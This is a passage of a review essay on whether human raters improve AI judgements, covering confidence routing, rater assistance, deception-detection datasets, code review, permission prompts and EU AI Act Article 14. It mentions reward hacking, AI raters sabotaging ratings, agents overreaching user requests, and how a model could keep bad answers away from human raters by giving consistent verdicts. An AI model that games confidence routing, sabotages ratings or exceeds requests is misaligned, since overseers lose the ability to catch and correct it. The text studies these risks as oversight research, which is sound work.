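The break-even rule shows why practice can turn a small gain into a loss. Suppose practice raised unaided accuracy by seven points both where the assistant was right and where it was wrong, while raters who saw reasoning and verdicts stayed at 86% and 45%. The gain from right verdicts would shrink from 14.7 points to 7.7, and the loss from wrong ones would grow from 16.5 points to 23.5. To break even, the assistant would then have to be right on 75% of sentences instead of 53%. It was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence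 set but on 87.7% of all sentences. This fits with the study's finding that when people rated every sentence, those with assistance did better than those without, although the AI alone did better than either.

### What verdicts do to a majority vote

Majority voting raised accuracy on the low-confidence set by about four points, both for unaided raters and for raters who saw quotes. It did not raise accuracy for raters who saw everything, so the harm from showing everything was greater after voting.

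Raters who have all read the same wrong verdict are likely to make the same mistake, which voting can't correct. Showing everything lowered individual raters' accuracy by four points, but it lowered the accuracy of the final labels on these sentences by more than twice as much.

The best threshold hardly changed with better raters, though they might have been expected to handle a larger share of the sentences. With unaided raters, a threshold of 0.70 gave 90.4% instead of 90.3%, and no form of assistance worked best with a threshold above 0.75. Jain and colleagues also considered giving raters different help at different confidence levels, such as quotes at low confidence and everything at medium confidence. This did no better than using one form throughout, probably because the AI was still more accurate than assisted raters at medium confidence.

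Practice is the most likely reason that unaided raters improved, but there are other possible reasons. Weaker raters may have left the pool. Raters could also join more than one experiment, so some may have learned to check facts by watching the assistant. Remembering particular sentences can't explain much, because raters in the second wave rated an average of 36 of the 611 sentences, or only about 6%. To measure the effect of practice properly, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and randomly assign who gets the assistant.

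### Routing on nine datasets

The fact-checking task suited routing because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Xu and colleagues tested whether routing also helps on other tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, also directed this project, so it is not a fully independent test.

The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged its stated confidence over the runs that gave that answer. Between November 2025 and February 2026, they collected answers from 420 lay raters on Prolific. Three to five people answered each question.

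These raters could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some "unaided" answers may have come partly from an AI. That could make the raters' mistakes more like GPT-5-mini's and reduce the gain from routing.

Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing experiments because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set thresholds and tested the results on the other 952:

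| Dataset | Task | Test items | People (majority vote) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Look up facts, often in several steps | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve logic and language puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
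| Hidden Agenda | Decide whether an AI is behaving suspiciously | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Decide whether an AI is behaving suspiciously | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Decide whether an AI is behaving suspiciously | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Raters judged an AI's actions only in the three deception datasets, which have 184 items in total. The other items were questions that raters answered themselves, so these items resemble oversight less closely than the fact-checking task did.

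The best routing rules reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of four correct answers in 952. Three of the four were in FACTS Search, the dataset most like the fact-checking study.

Such a small difference is weak evidence either way. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 1,500 items for a 90% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study. They had enough items in total, but setting 40% aside left too few for the test. They estimate that a study like theirs would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only 5.4% of the time. At the usual significance threshold, it would report a difference 5% of the time even if routing had no effect.

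### Why routing added so little

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of items. Replacing the AI's answers with people's would therefore have spoiled about three correct answers for every one it fixed. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, which had almost the same ceiling, it would have fixed nearly as many answers as it spoiled.

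Routing can still work with such a ratio if low confidence identifies items on which people do better than the AI, as it did in the fact-checking study. Xu and colleagues looked for such items among the lowest-confidence fifth of BIG-Bench and the lowest-confidence tenth of each other dataset. On the 122 of these items in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people's majority votes were right 35.2% of the time. Items that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so sending them to people gained nothing on average.

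FACTS Search was an exception. People were right on nine of its 20 low-confidence items, and the AI was right on six. This resembles the pattern in the fact-checking study, although a difference of three items could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5-mini's confidence partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination was about 0.80 (0.5 is chance) on a mixed set of 191 items from eight datasets, though some of that may only reflect differences between datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the AI was wrong four times in five, so a router that sent every question from that dataset to people would catch many AI errors. But people were wrong even more often on those questions, so they would correct few of the errors.

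### When confidence carries no information

On the three deception datasets, discrimination fell to about 0.50, meaning the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of measuring confidence and 20 ways of rescaling it, and none did noticeably better than chance.

Some of the rescaled scores were still quite well calibrated, matching the AI's actual accuracy to within about five points on average. But an AI can be this well calibrated by reporting nearly the same confidence on every item, which doesn't help decide which items a person should see.

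The result may look worse than it is because Xu and colleagues combined the three datasets before measuring discrimination. They report that GPT-5-mini was highly confident on SHADE-Arena but right on only 59% of all its items, compared with 85% and 87% on the other two datasets. Many wrong answers on SHADE-Arena could therefore have higher confidence than right answers elsewhere, even if confidence separated right from wrong answers within each dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the AI as underconfident on SHADE-Arena, with accuracy rising as confidence rose. Calculating discrimination separately for each dataset would help show whether combining them made the result look worse.

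Disagreement between people and the AI shows that people have something to add only if they are right more often than luck would explain. Xu and colleagues see promise in SHADE-Arena because people and the AI disagreed on 60% of its items. On a yes/no question, one side must be right whenever they disagree, so a perfect router would gain a great deal. But coin flips would also differ from the AI's answers about half the time, and a perfect router choosing between the AI and a coin flip would score about 80%.

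SHADE-Arena shows little sign of this. The researchers classed 71 of its 106 records as deceptive, so a rater who always answered "suspicious" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than either people or the AI. The labels may also partly explain the low scores. In the other 35 records, the AI did not complete a hidden task, but in some of them it may have tried and failed. A rater who noticed such an attempt and called it suspicious would have been marked wrong.

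People and the AI seemed to catch different things. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at recognizing manipulation in conversation, and the AI was better at recognizing technical threats. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better on questions with several steps. A router could use the type of task or the number of steps instead of confidence. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the items after seeing who had been right, so the patterns need testing on new items.

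### Showing the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance on the low-confidence items. In one, 46 people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement was on items the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant. People still chose one of the AI's suggestions on those items 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues describe as over-reliance.

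By the outcome measure used in the fact-checking study, raters did not over-rely on the AI, because their accuracy did not fall on the items where it was wrong. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so any average harm was probably small. The suggestions helped more where the AI was right, but this is not a sign of over-reliance either, since informative suggestions would normally have that effect.

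The 61% figure includes cases where people adopted a correct suggestion. The AI's most common answer was wrong on these items, but one of its two suggestions could still be right, and 22% of the suggestions people adopted were. So about 48% of the time, people gave a wrong answer that the AI had suggested, though some of them would probably have given the same answer unaided. People who rejected the suggestions were right more often (28.9%), but they may have rejected them because they already knew the answer.

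The suggestions may still have misled people on particular items. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority vote was right without them but wrong with them. However, each vote came from only about three people, and another three would sometimes reach a different answer even without assistance. A second unaided group would have shown how many of the 15 changes to expect by chance.

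The suggestions seem to have removed the benefit of voting, as the full display did in the fact-checking study. Voting raised unaided accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%, but assisted accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. Most of the gain that the suggestions gave individuals therefore disappears if a developer already combines several people's answers.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

In subtask delegation, the other form of assistance, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. The 59 participants answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and could change its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

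The table shows how many low-confidence test items each method got right, using majority votes:

| Dataset | Items | Unaided people | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
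| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation worked best on FACTS Search, where many questions depend on a chain of facts. Each fact is a natural subtask, and GPT-5-mini passed nearly half of the subtasks to people, who could look up the facts.

People contributed almost nothing to the gain on QuALITY, although it looks larger. They received only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the final answers were as accurate as the AI's own. The comparison mostly shows that GPT-5-mini found answers in long stories more reliably than people did.

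On GPQA Diamond, delegation produced one correct answer, compared with six from unaided people. These questions often require an expert to consider several constraints at once, which is hard to do when the question is split into subtasks. On some questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was high for every subtask, so none went to people, and the final answer was still wrong. The unaided score may be too high, though, because the correct answer was always listed first, which would have helped anyone who tended to pick the first option when unsure.

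Delegation failed on all 17 deception items because GPT-5-mini broke down the wrong problem. Raters were supposed to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of the conversation. For example, it turned one conversation about gardening into ten subtasks about gardening. It was confident about most such subtasks, so people received few of them, and the ones they received were not about whether the AI was deceptive.

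Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to create subtasks about the AI's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They haven't tested either. Highlighting would at least let a rater notice what the model missed, whereas a rater who sees only the model's subtasks depends on those subtasks covering the right questions.

They also suggest that delegation caused less over-reliance than the two suggestions did because people did not see the model's answers. But the interface they describe showed the AI's proposed answer with each subtask. People also supplied fewer than two of the nine or so answers behind a typical result, so the experiment shows little about how people respond to AI advice.

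### How far to trust the low-confidence results

Xu and colleagues report that on the low-confidence items, routing significantly beat both people and the AI, with or without assistance (p < 0.001). This result is hard to reconcile with the scores. Their statistical model estimates that the odds of a right answer were 2.6 times as high for routing with unaided people as for the AI alone. But the best such rule was right 39.3% of the time and the AI 37.7%, an odds ratio of only 1.07. The larger ratio probably comes from how the model adjusts for differences between participants and items. When the researchers analysed majority votes instead, no difference was significant.

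An error in breaking ties also affected 14 items and may have put the wrong questions in the low-confidence group. Correcting it requires collecting new answers, so Xu and colleagues kept the original results in the May 2026 version and left the correction for a later one.

The study also used only one AI model and no experts. Experts might well correct more of the AI's mistakes on GPQA Diamond than lay raters did, while a stronger model would leave fewer mistakes to correct. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study with expert raters or a stronger model.

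### Routing by disagreement

Combining people and AI has worked better on a task where people outperform the AI. In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found that people were significantly better than leading AI detectors at recognizing faked videos, especially in poor-quality footage. People and AI made different mistakes, and combining their judgements improved accuracy and eliminated high-confidence errors. Using the AI's confidence to decide which videos to send to people would have left many of those errors in place.

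*The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a rule that doesn't need confidence scores. A person and an AI judge each item separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The rule could therefore work on tasks such as deception detection, where the AI's confidence may carry no information. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, the gains are largest when people and AI are about equally accurate and their errors are not too closely correlated.

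Under this rule, two people have to agree against the AI to overturn its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, all errors are independent, and each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*. The rule then beats the AI alone if

(*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *q* / (1 − *q*)

In Hidden Agenda, individual raters were right 77.8% of the time, which is odds of 3.5 to 1. Squaring these odds gives about 12 to 1, so the rule would help as long as the AI was right less than about 92% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right on 81.7% of the items, and the rule would raise this to about 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because people make some of the same mistakes as one another and as the AI. In SHADE-Arena, individual raters were right less than half the time, so asking a second person would make the result worse.

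The rule needs at least one human judgement on every item, which takes more human work than sending people only the low-confidence items. But Xu and colleagues already have at least three human answers to each question, so they could test the rule without collecting more.

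## Are human raters still needed once AI raters are more accurate?

On most of the tasks described so far, the AI was more accurate than the raters, and adding raters to it raised accuracy by a few percentage points at best. Better models will leave people fewer errors to correct. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, for three reasons. AI abilities are uneven, so people may keep an advantage on some items. Human preferences are the standard for questions about human values. And AI raters might learn to deceive the people who depend on them.

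### How long will people keep an advantage?

An AI that is more accurate than human raters on average can still be less accurate on some items, as the fact-checking AI was on its 280 low-confidence sentences. But raters can improve accuracy only by correcting the AI's errors, so if the AI is right on 99% of items, even perfect raters would raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

The price of each correction need not rise as errors become rarer. It depends on people's lead over the AI on the items they receive:

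*ratings per extra correct verdict = ratings per item ÷ (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)*

In the first wave of the fact-checking study, this was 5.5 ÷ 0.108, or about 51 ratings. The number would have been the same with 28 low-confidence sentences instead of 280. Human rating stops being worthwhile when people lose their lead, and they had none on the low-confidence items Xu and colleagues tested. A developer therefore has to measure the lead again for each task and new model.

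Jain and colleagues also give a reason to keep human raters that doesn't depend on average accuracy. Training rewards a model for whatever its rater approves, so the model can learn to exploit that rater's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI rater that is right on 99% of ordinary answers could be wrong far more often on answers from a model that has trained against it for a long time. If a person also has to approve the answers, the model has to get past two raters with different weaknesses.

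This argument could hold even for very accurate AI raters. But the experiments described so far used fixed sets of items and no models trained to fool the raters, so they can't show how much protection human raters would provide.

### Preferences and facts

Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on some questions, because human preferences determine the answer. One example may be which of two refusals is kinder. The argument doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether phosphorus fertilizes algae, so it isn't a reason to keep people checking facts.

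Many rating tasks involve both facts and preferences. If a chatbot drafts a letter contesting a parking fine, an AI rater could check whether the rule cited in the letter exists, while a person judges whether the tone suits the sender.

Even on questions of preference, an individual rater can be wrong about what people want. Suppose the golden label is the answer that most people would choose after careful thought. A tired rater might match it 70% of the time, while an AI trained on many people's judgements might match it 80% of the time. The AI would then be the more accurate rater, even though the correct answer is still defined by what people would choose.

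Even if an AI could predict what a committee of thoughtful people would decide, a developer could check those predictions only by asking the committee some of the time. Jain and colleagues add that values change and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. These are good reasons to ask people regularly and carefully, but doing so takes far fewer people than rating every answer.

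### When the assistant is the model nobody trusts

Third, Jain and colleagues warn that AI systems may develop the ability to sabotage the rating process. They note that people can cheat too, but that institutions have much more experience guarding against human cheating.

Both ways of combining people and AI let the AI influence what people see. With routing by confidence, a model could keep a bad answer away from human raters by giving the same verdict on it in every run. In the fact-checking study, the hybrid used no human verdicts for 85% of the sentences.

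With rater assistance, the AI chooses the evidence, and even a word-for-word quote can be outdated or unrepresentative. Using a different model as the assistant would help only if the two models didn't have the same fault. A rater who searches alone gives a more independent check, and practised raters were about as accurate searching alone as with quotes.

If human raters are kept because the AI isn't trusted, they should check some items that the AI did not select, without its help. If an AI rater sabotages one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 200 verdicts has only an 18% chance of including a sabotaged one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 3,000, and the human rater still has to recognize the problem.

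### Can raters resist a persuasive AI?

Recent research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt Jain and colleagues' suggestion that people might be harder to fool than AI raters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. They had helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

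The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Under those limits, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received coaching.

People were poor at noticing when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The persuasive effects faded considerably over the following months, but that wouldn't help a rater, who gives a verdict within minutes.

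These were conversations about political opinions, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Raters have a question to answer and can look things up, so they may be harder to mislead. But when the fact-checking assistant gave reasons for its wrong verdicts, raters often accepted the verdicts, even though nobody had trained it to deceive.

A developer could limit the length of the assistant's arguments. This would probably weaken good advice as well as bad, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Showing short quotes instead of arguments avoids some of the problem, though the AI still chooses the quotes.

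### The case for a few experts

The opposing view is that developers should spend the money on better AI raters and have a few experts audit them. The cost of lay raters supports this view. At the rating speeds Jain and colleagues recorded, the three main hybrids required one and a half to two hours of paid human work for each verdict they improved.

One expert per low-confidence sentence could improve accuracy more than several first-wave raters did. If the expert were right on 95% of these sentences, the hybrid would gain 0.146 × 34.5, or about 5.0 percentage points, over the AI alone. The first-wave raters added 1.6 points with more than five ratings per sentence. Experts cost more per hour, but if the 95% assumption holds, they could cost several times as much and still be the better choice.

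Switching to a better model can also improve accuracy far more than adding people does. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was about 13 points more accurate than GPT-4o, while people added almost nothing to GPT-4o's accuracy. The researchers estimate that people would score below Sol alone, so letting them decide the final answer would cost money and lower accuracy.

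For factual questions, this is a strong case against having many lay raters check everything. The case is weaker for preferences, where a few experts can't represent everyone affected. It also depends on having experts who are more accurate than the AI they audit.

### When there are no golden labels

To show that combining people and AI works, researchers need answers they can trust more than those from people or AI alone. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and suggest that they may already be unavailable in some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

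Suppose an AI rater is wrong on 10 of 1,000 items and the expert auditing it is wrong on 20. If their errors are independent and there are two possible verdicts, they will disagree on about 30 items, and the expert will be wrong on about two thirds of those. If the expert counts every disagreement as an AI error, they will estimate the AI's accuracy at 97% instead of 99%. Even a perfect AI would score 98%, the expert's own accuracy.

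Label errors that are unrelated to the raters' errors make differences in accuracy look smaller but don't change the ranking. Shared errors are more dangerous. If lay raters and experts believe the same myth and only the AI gets the answer right, the study would count the AI's answer as an error and credit the hybrid for replacing it with a wrong one.

A small number of such labels could matter. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the first-wave raters' majority votes beat the AI by about 30 verdicts. Correcting a label that the raters had wrongly agreed with, and the AI had not, would take one right verdict from the raters and give one to the AI, so fifteen such corrections, on about 5% of the sentences, would erase the lead. Jain and colleagues' checks suggest that their labels were very accurate, and any errors that the experts shared with the AI would have made the raters' lead look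 too small. But a study with less reliable experts could easily find a gain of this size where none exists.

Researchers can plant errors themselves, so that they know the right verdicts in advance and don't need better experts. Irons and colleagues did this by making 30% of an AI's answers wrong. But people can only plant errors they can think of, and oversight of very capable systems also has to catch errors that nobody anticipated.

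Another option is to give experts more time on the items where they and the AI disagree, and to let them read the AI's reasons. This would correct some mistakes in the labels, but it would also expose the experts to AI persuasion and miss any mistake they share with the AI.

### Reviewing AI-written code

People at software companies already check large amounts of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output using AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half.

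| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes had tripled, so people commented on roughly two thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't capture whether the code will be hard to maintain. The result is therefore weak evidence that the lost human review had added little. The code had no golden labels, so the study can't show how many bugs the missing reviews would have caught.

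AI-written changes also seem to take more of reviewers' time. At this company, they took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds.

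Companies disagree about how involved people should be in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

### Approving an agent's actions

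AI agents often ask permission before they act, for example before deleting a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. It then gave the same commands to an automated check:

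| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89.0%. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, because the testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers' attention also faded during a session, and the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

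Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment also doesn't show how often the automated check would block a safe command. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures but are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

People did better in a smaller experiment on stopping actions that a user hadn't asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent handling everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People asked to approve each action separately stopped about 60% of these, and an automated reviewer stopped about 54%. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be chance.

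The two tasks differed in several ways, including length, but the results fit the distinction between facts and preferences. Whether a command will destroy data is a technical question, whereas users have some authority over what they want done. Anthropic's data also fit this distinction, since users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though plans are also rarer and easier to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found 31 in which the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action.

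### What developers propose

Developers have said more publicly about approving actions than about dividing rating work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to send people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions. This is hybridisation with impact as a second criterion, so an action can go to a person even when the AI is confident about it. Anthropic made automated checking the default for many users of its coding agent in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

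Jain and colleagues say that people today help train and evaluate AI raters. If AI raters take over the rest of the work, people could still write the rules they apply. People would then judge far fewer individual answers, but a mistake in one rule could affect a very large number of AI ratings.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, however accurate they are. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

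These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not require a person and an AI to be more accurate together than the AI alone, although Jain and colleagues call this complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under the article. Article 14 also doesn't generally cover people who rate chatbot answers for training, because they are not overseeing a high-risk system in use.

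Where the article does apply, making overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the fact-checking study, raters often followed the assistant's wrong verdicts despite repeated warnings.
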